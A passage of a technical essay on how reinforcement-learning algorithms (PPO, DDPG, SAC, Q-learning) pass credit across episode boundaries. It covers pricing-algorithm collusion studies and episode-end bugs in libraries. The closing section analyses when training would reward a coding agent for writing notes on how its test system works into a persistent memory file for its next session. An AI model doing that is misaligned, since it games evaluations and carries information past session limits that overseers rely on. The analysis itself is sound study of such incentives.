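| Bootstrapped | +0.49 | −0.50 |
| No cut | +0.49 | +0.44 |

With true termination, the advantage is r(t) − V(s(t)). The value V(s(t)) doesn't depend on the agent's current action, so the actions' advantages differ only by the loss of 1/2. PPO therefore learns to defect, as REINFORCE did.

At a bootstrapped boundary, an informed critic adds γ × 1 to the advantage of cooperating, so the advantage of cooperating minus that of defecting becomes γ − 1/2. An uninformed critic adds the same amount to both advantages, so the difference stays at −1/2.

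With no cut, the result for the informed critic is still γ − 1/2. The next round's reward is 1 higher after cooperation, but the informed critic's estimate already includes this, so the next comparison δ(t+1) adds nothing. The uninformed critic's estimate doesn't include it, so the extra 1 appears in δ(t+1), and the running sum passes it back to the earlier action with weight γλ. The difference is then γλ − 1/2.

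For example, suppose the agent cooperates half the time, it has just defected, and both critics have learned from targets that continue across rounds. The average reward is −0.25 per round, so the uninformed critic values every round at −25. The informed critic values a round at −24.5 after cooperation and −25.5 after defection.

- Using the informed critic, cooperating now has an advantage of −1 + 0.99 × (−24.5) + 25.5 = +0.245. Defecting has −0.5 + 0.99 × (−25.5) + 25.5 = −0.245.
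- Using the uninformed critic, the same one-step comparison gives −0.75 for cooperating and −0.25 for defecting, so defecting looks better.
- With no cut, the next round adds 0.9405 × 0.5 = +0.47 after cooperating and −0.47 after defecting. The uninformed totals become −0.28 and −0.72, so cooperating looks better.

No one appears to have published a run of PPO in this game, so the six values are predictions.

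PPO should pass the original test, where γ = 0, because both general forms become −1/2 whatever the critic's inputs and whatever happens at the boundary. The correlation between successive actions that misled the Q-learner has no comparable effect on PPO. PPO's critic scores situations and doesn't take the present action as an input, so any error in V(s(t)) applies equally to both actions.

### How good the critic has to be

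Real critics fall somewhere between informed and uninformed. Let v be the extra value that a critic assigns to a round following cooperation, so that v is 1 for the informed critic and 0 for the uninformed one. The difference between the two advantages is then

γv − 1/2 at a bootstrapped boundary, and γλ + γ(1 − λ)v − 1/2 with no cut.

At a bootstrapped boundary, PPO encourages cooperation only if v is above about 0.505, meaning the critic has learned slightly more than half of the true effect. With no cut, the observed reward contributes 0.94 and the critic at most 0.05, so PPO encourages cooperation even if the critic has learned nothing.

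This suggests that the two kinds of run would differ early in training, when the critic has not yet learned to distinguish the two situations. With no cut, PPO should favor cooperation from the first batch. With a bootstrapped boundary, it should start by discouraging cooperation and reverse only once v passes the threshold. If cooperation became very rare before then, the critic would have few examples to learn from, and the agent might go on defecting for a long time. PPO's objective can include a bonus for keeping the policy random, which would make this less likely.

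The critic often matters more than it does in this game, where the benefit arrives after a single round. The delivery robot received 10 units fifty steps after plugging in. If nothing cuts the sum off and the critic's input includes the battery gauge, those units still count for about 6. Without the gauge, each step of delay multiplies the credit by γλ = 0.94 instead of 0.99. After fifty steps, the 10 units count for less than half a unit, which is less than the 1 unit the robot loses by plugging in, so PPO trains it not to plug in.

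The break-even delay is about 37 steps without the gauge and about 229 with it. Schulman and colleagues similarly describe γλ as a steeper discount that cuts off noise from long delays. So when an effect is long delayed, nearly all the credit for it may come through the critic, if the critic can detect the relevant change in the environment.

### Three conditions for the critic's influence

As in the robot example, the critic passes credit for a real effect back to an earlier episode only if the environment carries something over, the critic's inputs reveal it, and the algorithm bootstraps at the boundary.

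The table shows what happens if either of the last two fails. The need for persistent state is less obvious. Suppose the environment replaced the "last action" with a coin flip before every round. An informed critic would still learn that rounds marked "cooperated" are worth 1 more. If the algorithm bootstrapped from the state that the agent's action would have left behind, the difference in favor of cooperating would still be +0.49. The agent would look farsighted, but it would give up 1/2 in every round without improving later episodes, because the coin flip would erase its action.

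The critic learns the same gap of 1 even if its own training target stops at the end of every round, because the whole benefit of earlier cooperation arrives within the round being valued. If the actor's advantage formula bootstraps at the boundary, the advantage can then carry that gap back to the previous round. A designer who wanted to prevent this would have to check both the critic's target and the actor's advantage, and software doesn't always mark boundaries correctly.

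It also makes little difference if the actor can observe its last action. Let Δ be the probability that it cooperates after cooperating minus the probability that it cooperates after defecting. With an accurate informed critic, trained on targets that continue across rounds, the difference between the two advantages becomes

(γ − 1/2)/(1 − γΔ)

The denominator is always positive for γ below 1, so the sign doesn't change, but the size can change a lot. For an agent that repeats its last action, Δ = 1 and the difference rises to 49, because one act of cooperation would lead to a long run of others.

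The length of an episode is a further complication for anyone trying to test PPO this way. Group the rounds into episodes of n rounds, with true termination at the end of each. Every action except the last now affects a later reward in the same episode. With an informed critic, the average difference between the advantages over the episode is

γ(n − 1)/n − 1/2

which is −0.005 for two rounds and +0.16 for three. So an agent that can't tell which round it is in will learn to cooperate in three-round episodes, even though its training is fully myopic across episodes. If it could count the rounds, it would learn to cooperate in the first two and defect in the last. Cooperation is therefore evidence of credit across episodes only if the test isolates actions whose benefit falls after the boundary.

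The length of PPO's data segments has almost no effect by comparison. With an uninformed critic and no cut, the last action in each segment gets no credit for the reward that follows it. In a 128-step segment, this lowers the average difference only from 0.44 to 0.43.

### Does PPO follow the gradient of any objective?

The argument that REINFORCE is myopic relied on its update being the gradient of one episode's expected return. Algorithms with a discount, including PPO, don't quite have this property, but that alone doesn't show that the argument fails for them.

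The problem is a missing factor. Suppose that the aim is to maximize the discounted return from the start of an episode, r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …. The correct gradient then contains discounting in two places:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where Q is itself a discounted sum of the rewards from step t onwards. The outer factor γᵗ gives less weight to decisions made later in the episode. At γ = 0.99, the hundredth step after the start counts for 37% as much as the start. Most implementations leave this factor out, so that the agent learns from late decisions as strongly as from early ones. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, study the resulting mismatch between the theory and the code.

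Nota and Thomas proved that the update without the outer factor need not be the gradient of any objective. In their counterexample, the agent makes up to two decisions, each governed by its own parameter. The first action either ends the episode or leads to a second state, where the right choice earns a reward of 1. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the probabilities of the choices that lead to the reward, and σ₁′ and σ₂′ are their slopes, then the update to the first parameter is γσ₁′σ₂ and the update to the second is σ₁σ₂′.

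If the update were the gradient of an objective, the derivative of its first component with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to the first parameter. These derivatives are γσ₁′σ₂′ and σ₁′σ₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any objective.

Another of their examples shows that the update can produce a bad policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ is 0. Always choosing action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing action 2 earns −1, then 2, then −100. Action 1 looks better by 2 at the first decision and worse by 4 at the second. Without the outer factor, both decisions count equally, so training moves towards action 2. The resulting policy has the lowest possible first reward and the lowest possible total, −99. With the outer factor,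 the second decision would have had zero weight, and training would have moved towards action 1.

Nota and Thomas then examined the papers behind eight popular policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO. All eight implementations omitted the outer factor, but only one paper pointed this out, and two made false claims about the gradient. They didn't count PPO's paper among the misleading ones, since it defines a separate objective for each batch. That objective does have a gradient when the data and the advantages are held fixed. Their theorem covers the case where changing the policy also changes the data, and a version of their paper revised in October 2026 states this limit explicitly.

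The practical consequences may be small when γ is close to 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) showed that the usual update equals the gradient of the undiscounted episode return plus an error at most proportional to 1 − γ. The error occurs because the update ignores part of the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. If γ rises towards 1 fast enough as the learning steps shrink, the method has the usual convergence guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return.

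None of this weakens the claim that training is myopic across episodes. Both proofs assume that episodes are independent and that no reward follows the final state. The update they analyze contains no reward from later episodes, so it gives no credit for what happens after an episode ends, whether or not it is the gradient of an objective.

The results are more informative about myopia within an episode. With γ at 0.99, PPO's update mostly ignores effects that take much more than 100 steps to appear. This isn't always the same as maximizing the discounted return from the start of the episode, because the agent makes a new short-sighted comparison at every step and all the comparisons count equally. In Nota and Thomas's example with the total of −99, the agent is fully myopic within the episode, yet it doesn't even end up with the best immediate reward at the start.

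In the past-self game with one-round episodes, the missing factor γᵗ makes no difference, because every action is the first in its episode and γᵗ is always 1. The update is also the gradient of some objective in each of the six cases, since the policy has only one parameter and any smooth function of one variable is the derivative of another function. Under true termination, PPO's objective is −p/2, the part of the present round's reward that depends on the present choice. With a bootstrapped boundary and an informed critic, it is 0.49p. The average reward over many rounds is (p − 1)/2, so maximizing the first objective leads to the lowest long-run reward in the game and maximizing the second leads to the highest.

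## Critics that score actions: off-policy actor-critics and pricing simulations

PPO avoids the Q-learner's mistake in the past-self game because its critic never compares actions. The best-known actor-critic algorithms whose critics do compare actions are deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which engineers use mostly for robots and other machines with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. Both algorithms train their actors on estimates of Q(s,a), so they could repeat the Q-learner's mistake.

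### How DDPG and SAC learn

Both algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer, which often holds a million of them. Each entry records a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. They train on random samples from the buffer.

DDPG's actor is a function μ(s) that gives a single action for each state, and the algorithm adds random noise to that action to explore. For each sampled step, it moves the critic's estimate Q(s,a) towards

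r + γ(1 − d)Q(s′, μ(s′))

where d marks a true end, as in PPO's formula. It then adjusts the actor to increase Q(s, μ(s)). If the critic's estimate rises with the force on a joint, the actor learns to push harder.

SAC's actor samples actions from a probability distribution, and SAC adds a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. Otherwise the actor learns in much the same way, by shifting towards actions that the critic scores highly.

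PPO's advantage estimates include the rewards that followed each action. In DDPG and SAC, rewards reach the actor only through the critic, so if the critic ranks two actions wrongly, the actor learns to prefer the worse one.

The algorithms also differ in how old their data can be. Seohong Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* classes PPO as "on-policy" because it needs fresh data from the current policy and can reuse it only to a limited degree. "Off-policy" methods, including DDPG and SAC, can learn from data of any age and origin because their critics take the action as an input. A stored step is therefore informative about that action whichever policy chose it, but only if the state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next.

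### How old data could mislead the critic

The following argument is an inference from how these algorithms work, not an experimental result. Suppose the action a in the past-self game can take any value from 0 (defect) to 1 (cooperate). The reward is the previous action, minus a/2, minus 1/2. As before, γ is 0 and the agent observes nothing, so DDPG's critic learns how reward varies with a across the replay buffer.

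If the actor's output has drifted while the buffer filled, the critic makes the Q-learner's mistake and credits a with part of the benefit of the previous action. If the critic fits a straight line, its slope is

−1/2 + Var(μ)/(Var(μ) + σ²)

where Var(μ) is the variance of the actor's output over the buffer and σ² is the variance of the exploration noise. This is the continuous version of the earlier formula for the Q-learner's error. The slope is positive, meaning that cooperation looks worthwhile, whenever the actor's output has varied more than the noise.

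A modest drift can be enough to make the actor cooperate more here, whereas with two actions the policy had to swing between near-opposite behaviors. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the actor's output has moved evenly from 0.6 down to 0.2. The slope is then about +0.07, and the actor begins to cooperate more. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope would be −0.25 and the actor would keep defecting. These figures are only a guide, because a neural network can fit a curve rather than a straight line, and the actor follows the curve's slope at its present action. That slope may be lower at the edge of the range the actor has covered.

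The random sampling breaks up the order of the steps, but it doesn't remove the error, because each stored reward already contains the effect of the action before it. Marking every round as the true end of an episode was enough to make PPO defect, but it doesn't help here. It removes only the critic's estimate of the future, and this error is in the reward itself. A DDPG agent could therefore learn to cooperate across episode boundaries even with γ at 0 and every boundary correctly marked.

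The effect occurs only when the stored steps come from varied policies. If the actor stops changing much, newer steps gradually replace the older ones, Var(μ) shrinks, and defecting looks better again. Cooperation might therefore come and go, as it did with the Q-learner. SAC's bonus for randomness increases σ², which should make SAC less prone to the error than DDPG. As with the Q-learner, adding the previous action to the inputs would remove the error. PPO is much less prone to it, partly because each batch comes from nearly one policy.

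### Spontaneous coupling between learners

Economists have studied a similar error in algorithms that set prices. In their standard model, Bertrand competition, firms choose prices simultaneously and customers favor the cheaper seller. The competitive price is the one at which no firm can gain by changing its price alone. The higher monopoly price maximizes the firms' combined profit. In many simulations, algorithms that nobody programmed to cooperate have set prices above the competitive level, called "supracompetitive" prices.

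Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, offer an explanation that doesn't require either algorithm to look ahead. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by g, a number between 1 and 2, and split equally. Investing costs a player 2 − g, whatever the other does, and gives the other player g. Both players use Q-learning with γ = 0.9, choose at random in a tenth of rounds, and have no memory of past play.

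When g was high, the players cooperated most of the time, with short bouts of defection. At g = 1.8, mutual cooperation earns each player 3.6, but a player who explores by defecting earns 3.8. The estimate for defecting gradually rises until one player switches. The other player now earns only 1.8 by cooperating, so that player soon switches too. Mutual defection earns 2, which lowers both players' estimates for defecting. They rarely try cooperating during this time, so their estimates for cooperating stay close to the value of mutual cooperation, and both return to it.

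Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", because the two learners explore independently but their estimates rise and fall together. In a continuous-time approximation where both players start with the same estimates, they prove that cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8 this is two-thirds, far above the rates that researchers normally use.

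Spontaneous coupling is the same error that the Q-learner makes in the past-self game, with a rival in place of the agent's past self. The formula for that error gives Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold. In a coupled pair, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε/2 in some periods and ε/2 in others. When the data are pooled, a player's cooperation appears to raise the probability that the other cooperates by at most (1 − ε)², a maximum reached when the two kinds of period are equally common. The other's cooperation raises a player's payoff by g, and the player's own cooperation lowers it by 2 − g. Cooperation can therefore look worthwhile only if g(1 − ε)² exceeds 2 − g, and solving for ε gives the threshold.

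The threshold doesn't contain γ because a learner without memory has only one state, which makes the future term in its target the same for both actions. The discount factor may still affect how long cooperation lasts. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) finds that such learners should eventually reach the competitive outcome if they explore enough, but that the time this takes grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors.

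Banchio and Mantegazza also analyze a small market with γ at 0. Two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns more by charging 0.5, whatever its rival charges. Yet two Q-learners can settle on 2, four times the competitive price, depending on their starting estimates. Each then earns 1, compared with 0.625 if both charged 0.5. Because γ is 0, future profit has no weight, so neither firm can be charging 2 to protect it.

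The effect disappears if, after each round, the algorithm updates its estimates for every price using what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. When both firms charge 2, each learns that 0.5 would have earned 1.25. Once both switch to 0.5, each also learns that returning to 2 alone would earn nothing. From any starting point, the firms end up at the competitive price. This isolates the cause, which is that the original algorithm compares prices using rewards from different rounds. A replay buffer doesn't provide the same-round comparison, because it contains only the reward for the action that the agent took.

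The error also occurs outside Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines firms that repeatedly estimate the effects of their prices and then choose the price that looks best. Even when the firms experiment independently, their prices become correlated and rise above the competitive level, without any punishment for undercutting. DDPG and SAC similarly alternate between estimating and optimizing, although the firms in that model don't have an actor and a critic.

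### When agents remember what their rivals did

High prices are harder to interpret when agents have memory and γ is above 0. A firm may then keep its price high because it has learned that undercutting provokes a price war. This is ordinary planning within one long episode and doesn't require a misleading correlation.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) study a case of this kind in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their learner sees both players' last actions, uses γ = 0.6, and plays against a copy of itself that shares its table of estimates. They prove that if the table starts with suitably optimistic values, a learner that begins by always defecting will reach a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if the two players chose the same action last time and defects otherwise. This proof assumes no exploration, but they also prove that a cooperative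 policy emerges with high probability when exploration and the learning rate are small. In their experiments, a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network and learns from a replay buffer, also reached Pavlov.

Cooperation is a sensible plan against a Pavlov player. In the main example, the gain from defecting is an eighth of the loss from the following round of mutual defection, so defecting is worthwhile only if γ is below 0.125. But learning this policy also depends on a correlation. Without exploration, two players with the same table always choose the same action, so the learner gets no data on what happens when only one of them defects. The experiment therefore doesn't separate planning from the pooled-data error.

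Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, directly compare SAC and PPO. In each run, two agents with the same algorithm competed in one of three markets. In the standard market, the cheaper firm wins every customer. The second market adds a limit on how much each firm can supply. In the third, the logit market, the more expensive firm keeps some of its customers. All agents saw both firms' previous prices. The discount factor was 0.95 for tabular Q-learning and 0.99 for the other algorithms.

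The table gives average prices over 50 runs, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price:

| Algorithm | Standard | Limited supply | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| DQN | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PPO, choosing from 15 prices | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| PPO, any price in the range | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

In the logit market, the average price was about 15% above the competitive price with Q-learning, about 6% above it with SAC, and at the competitive price with PPO using continuous prices.

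The closest comparison is between SAC and the continuous version of PPO, since both are actor-critic algorithms and they had the same γ, inputs and network size. SAC's prices were higher in all three markets, as the pooled-data argument predicts. The agents saw the previous prices but couldn't see how the rival's policy had changed during training, which was also relevant.

But the two algorithms differ in other ways. SAC's learning rate was six times PPO's, and its bonus for randomness could also raise prices. In the standard market, prices run from 0 to 1 and the competitive price is 0, so a firm that priced at random would charge 0.5 on average, which is the monopoly price. Deng and colleagues attribute PPO's lower prices to better exploration, which they think helps it avoid getting stuck on a poor strategy. DQN's results also fit poorly with the pooled-data explanation. DQN uses an action-value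 estimate and a replay buffer, yet its prices in the logit market were almost the same as those of PPO with 15 prices.

PPO doesn't guarantee competitive prices either. With both versions, prices ended above the competitive level in all 50 runs of the market with limited supply. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that PPO and DQN could both learn to charge prices above the competitive level in a separate market simulation.

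### Does stored data raise prices?

A year later, the same team tested tabular Q-learning, DQN and PPO, but not SAC, in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025). They measured profits on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. In the logit market, PPO scored about 0, DQN 0.1 and Q-learning 0.6. They suggest that replay makes DQN less likely to settle on high prices because random sampling breaks up the correlations between successive steps.

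Other evidence suggests that replay doesn't raise prices by itself. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes one study in which replay somewhat reduced collusion among Q-learners and another in which DQN didn't collude with or without replay. These results are compatible with the argument about DDPG, but they suggest a limit to it. A large buffer makes the critic change slowly, which may prevent the swings in behavior that create the misleading correlation.

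An experiment by Deng and colleagues gives more support to the planning explanation. When they hid the rival's prices from tabular Q-learners and showed them only their own last one or two prices, prices fell close to the competitive level. If hidden information were the main cause of high prices, hiding more information should have raised prices. An agent that can't see its rival's price can't respond directly to undercutting, so it has a harder time learning to punish it. The result isn't decisive against the pooled-data explanation, though, because an agent's own last price is a clue to whether both firms are in a high-price period, and a learner that can tell the periods apart is less likely to confuse their rewards.

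A third experiment in the same study suggests the opposite. Deng and colleagues trained two Q-learners together in the logit market, then froze the policy of one and trained a new PPO or DQN agent against it. The frozen agent charged around 1.75 to 1.80, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The new agents learned to charge about 1.60 and mostly earned more than they would have if both firms had charged the monopoly price. Undercutting should have been less profitable if the frozen policy punished it effectively.

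Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion about the best-known evidence for punishment. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that Q-learners cut their prices after a rival undercut them, then returned to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this pattern, but their tests on frozen policies didn't support the idea that the price cuts were a deterrent. They conclude that high prices persist because the agents never try the profitable deviations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows theoretically that Q-learners can sustain high prices with policies that contain no punishment.

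Memory and a positive discount factor therefore make planning possible, but agents that have both aren't necessarily planning. The clearest evidence for the pooled-data error comes from designs that remove one or the other. Banchio and Mantegazza's prisoner's dilemma removes memory, and their two-price market also sets γ to 0. Both use Q-learning, and the correlation depends on a rival that is learning at the same time. In the past-self game, an agent has to produce the correlation alone, through changes in its own behavior.

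Repeating the comparison of SAC and PPO with γ at 0 would help separate the explanations. An agent that kept its price high to avoid a price war would no longer benefit from doing so, while an agent misled by old data would still overprice. The experimenters would also have to switch off exploration before measuring prices to rule out the effect of SAC's bonus for randomness.

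## Time limits and automatic resets: how value can leak across an episode boundary

The PPO calculations assumed that the algorithm correctly identifies where each episode ends. Training code does this using one or two true-or-false flags that the environment returns with each reward. Whether an action gets credit for a later episode can depend on which flag the environment sets, which observation it returns with that flag, and how the learning code uses the flag and observation.

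### When a time limit counts as an end

Designers often stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, even when the task has no natural end, because frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues examined what happens when the algorithm treats such a stop as a true end, with zero value afterward.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 unit of reward per step and could walk forever. At γ = 0.99, its true value is 100 at every step. If training cuts each episode off after 300 steps and treats the cutoff as a terminal state, the remaining discounted reward is about 95 at the first step but only 1 at the last. The robot's observations may be the same at both steps, so a critic that isn't given the time step learns an average, here about 69.

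If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the critic's target should include its value estimate for the last state, as PPO's does when data collection stops partway through an episode. For the walking robot, the target at the last step is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as at every other step.

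Pardo and colleagues compared these choices in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1 and each episode lasted at most three steps. They trained three Q-learners, with these results:

- A learner that treated the time limit as an end headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.
- A learner that also saw the remaining time stayed put when neither goal was within reach.
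- A learner that bootstrapped from the last state always headed for the goal worth 50.

Their formula shows how the first learner's values went wrong. It correctly gives 49 for a cell next to the large goal, but only 31.3 for a cell two moves away, which would be worth 47.5 without a time limit. For a cell four moves away, it gives 12.0 instead of 44.6, so a nearby goal worth 20 looks better.

Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping at the time limit with PPO on simulated robots, using ten random seeds per task. They trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps, then tested them for up to a million steps. Bootstrapping clearly improved performance on both. A hopper trained with bootstrapping in 200-step episodes learned to keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a third task, a ball pushed a cube to a series of targets.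 After training in 50-step episodes, the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than standard PPO did.

A hopper that could observe the remaining time, and was trained to treat the time limit as the true end of the task, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. The dive gained distance, and the fall afterward didn't reduce its return because the episode was over.

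All these environments reset fully, so bootstrapping gave the agents no incentive to increase reward in the next episode. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent trained with their method never experiences a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next.

### Two flags instead of one

Much research code reaches its environments through OpenAI's Gym or its successor, *Gymnasium* (2024). Older versions of Gym returned a single flag, "done", whenever an environment needed resetting. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled time limits correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

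Gym 0.26 replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers had considered making "done" also encode why the episode stopped, but old code would have kept running and silently ignored the reason. If a time limit is part of the task, reaching it counts as termination, and the agent should be able to see how much time remains.

Both of PPO's advantage formulas contain the factor 1 − d, but d should be set differently in each. In the one-step comparison δ(t), d should be 1 only after termination. In the running sum A(t), it should be 1 after either termination or a time limit. At a time limit, these settings give the bootstrapped boundary from the past-self game. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, gets the same result by adding γV(s(t+1)) to the last reward at a time limit and then treating the episode as over. *Source code for duo_ai.algorithms.ppo*, from duo-ai,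 copies this method.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that PPO's official code treats time limits and true terminations alike, setting the value afterwards to zero. The post describes this as wrong but reproduces it to match the original code. Setting the value to zero does, however, prevent reward from the next episode from leaking into the current one through the value estimate.

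Practitioners disagree about how much this hurts performance. Josh00-Lu proposed a correction to CleanRL, another popular library, in *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*. Two users replied that the correction brought large gains and closed the gap with Stable-Baselines3 on their environments. Another found little difference on standard robot tasks but some benefit where episodes often reach the time limit. A maintainer said he had left the correction out partly because an extensive evaluation had shown no effect.

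For Atari games, the official code uses a wrapper that marks each lost life as the end of an episode, even though a game such as Breakout continues with the same wall of bricks. PPO therefore gives the agent no credit for any benefit that clearing bricks in one life brings to the next. The ICLR Blog Track post cites one group that warned the wrapper could harm performance and another that advised against using it.

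### The observation after the end

Training usually runs many copies of an environment in parallel. To avoid waiting for the slowest, the software resets each copy as soon as its episode ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes three ways Gymnasium can handle these resets.

In "same-step" mode, the environment resets immediately. It returns the old episode's last reward and flags together with the *new* episode's first observation, and stores the old episode's final observation in a separate field. In "next-step" mode, the default, the environment returns the final observation and resets on the following call, ignoring the action the agent chose. The third mode leaves resetting to the programmer.

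A short example shows what can go wrong in same-step mode. Two episodes of two steps each follow one another, and the second starts from a much better position. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 1, λ is 0.95 and the critic is perfectly accurate. Both episodes end in true termination. The last three columns give the advantages that PPO would compute if the first episode's end flag were correct, missing, or attached to transition 3 by mistake:

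| Transition | Episode | Reward | V before the action | Flag correct | Flag missing | Flag one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9.5 | 4.99 |
| 2 | First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5.25 |
| 3 | Second | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 | Second | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct flag, everything went as the critic expected, so every advantage is zero. Without it, the one-step comparison takes the second episode's starting value of 10 for the value that follows transition 2:

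δ(2) = 1 + 10 − 1 = 10

The last action of the first episode gets the second episode's full starting value, 10, as its advantage, and the running sum passes 95% of that back to the action before it. If the episode-end flag comes one step late, the same 10 still enters at transition 2. The late flag also wrongly removes the future value from transition 3, giving it an advantage of −5, which offsets part of the leak.

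A programmer can easily apply a flag one step late. PPO's official code stores each flag with the observation that *follows* the end of an episode, marking that observation as the first of the next episode. The advantage at step t must therefore use the flag stored at t + 1. Using the flag stored at t instead gives the results in the last column of the table.

Next-step mode has a less obvious leak. It produces an extra transition from the old episode's final observation to the new episode's first, which *The Value of Autoresetting* says programmers must leave out of training. Otherwise, the critic learns that the final observation is worth about γ times the next episode's starting value. At the next time limit, code that correctly bootstraps from the final observation will credit the last action with that value. The post's sample code appears to reverse the exclusion rule for the first transition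 of a batch, keeping it only when it should be dropped.

### Boundary errors in published code

Bug reports describe errors in both directions. Berthelot's *BraxAutoResetWrapper discards terminal observation, breaking correct value bootstrapping on truncation* describes a leak in MuJoCo Playground, a robot-training library from Google DeepMind. The library's reset code overwrote the final observation without saving it, so learning code that bootstrapped at a time limit would use the value of the next episode's starting position.

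Berthelot wrote that this affected every PPO and SAC implementation built on the library. That may be too broad, because Google's PPO code for the related Brax library, reproduced in the Chinese blog post *强化学习_截断情况下的GAE计算*, builds a mask from the truncation flag that can exclude the affected steps. *Preserve terminal observation in BraxAutoResetWrapper for truncation bootstrap* (dparikh79, May 2026) proposed saving the missing observation. A maintainer called the report "a really good catch" but noted that the learning code would also have to use the saved observation.

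In off-policy methods, value can leak through the replay buffer. *Truncation not handled correctly when optimize_memory_usage=True* (samlobel, 2024) describes a setting that saves memory by storing each observation only once. The buffer then uses the next stored observation as the next state, and after a time limit that observation belongs to a new episode. CleanRL's DQN code looked up the correct final observation, but with this setting on, the buffer did not use it.

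RLlib, a library for large-scale training, had the opposite problem. MatthewCWeston (2026) reported in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* that RLlib's PPO code marked every episode as terminated, even those that had only been cut off. A reviewer printed the critic's targets for an environment that counted from 0 to 10 and gave a reward of 1 per step. When the episode ran to its end, the target at a count of 5 was 4.90. When a batch boundary cut the episode off after that step, the target was 1.00, as if no more reward were coming. An error like this shortens the agent's horizon even within an episode.

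### When a leak becomes an incentive

If the reset erases everything, a leak gives the agent no reason to help the next episode. In the four-transition example, the second episode's starting value is 10 whatever the agent does at transition 2, so every action that ends the episode there receives the same bonus.

The leak can still do harm. If the agent can either end the episode or continue from a poor position, the bonus favors ending it. A game-playing agent might learn to lose quickly because the critic assigns a higher value to a fresh start than to a difficult position. When a fixed time limit ends the episode, the agent can't change the timing, but the leak means that its final state doesn't affect the value estimate. A robot that is about to fall gets the same estimate as a steady one because the algorithm uses the value of the next upright start for both.

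When state persists across episodes, the next episode's starting value depends on what the agent has done. If the critic's input reflects the relevant difference, the same coding error rewards the agent for actions that raise that value. If one action at transition 2 led to a start worth 10 and another to a start worth 4, the first would get 6 more units of advantage. A missing flag at midnight would be enough to teach the delivery robot to plug in.

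Correct code can have this effect too. Intel Labs' *Handling Time Limits* documents NetworkGym, a simulator of communication networks that divides each session into episodes of fixed length. When an episode reaches its limit, the simulator reports truncation and keeps running, so the next episode begins in the same network, in the state where the last one ended. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping from that state, which is the standard way to correct value estimates at a time limit. If the critic's inputs capture what carries over, bootstrapping here also credits actions with reward from the following episode, so training is no longer myopic across episodes.

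### An agent that leaves notes for its next run

Consider a coding agent that PPO trains in sessions of limited length. Each session starts with a new task and an empty conversation, but the code repository persists, along with a memory file that the agent reads at the start. Near the end of a session, the agent can write down how the test system works. This costs 1 unit of reward in the present session and earns 4 extra units in the next. The following estimates are illustrative. They assume that γ is close to 1 and that the extra reward arrives early in the next session:

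| What the code does at the session's end | Net credit for writing the note |
|---|---|
| Sets "terminated" | −1 |
| Sets "truncated" and bootstraps from the final observation | Between −1 and about +3 |
| Sets "truncated" but bootstraps from the next session's first observation | About +3 |
| Sets no flag | About +3 |

The second row is uncertain because the final observation differs from anything at the start of a session. It contains a long conversation about a finished task, and the agent never acts on it, so the critic gets no direct training on what follows. The critic may still have learned from other sessions that useful notes tend to precede high reward. If it recognizes the new note as useful, it will pass some credit back.

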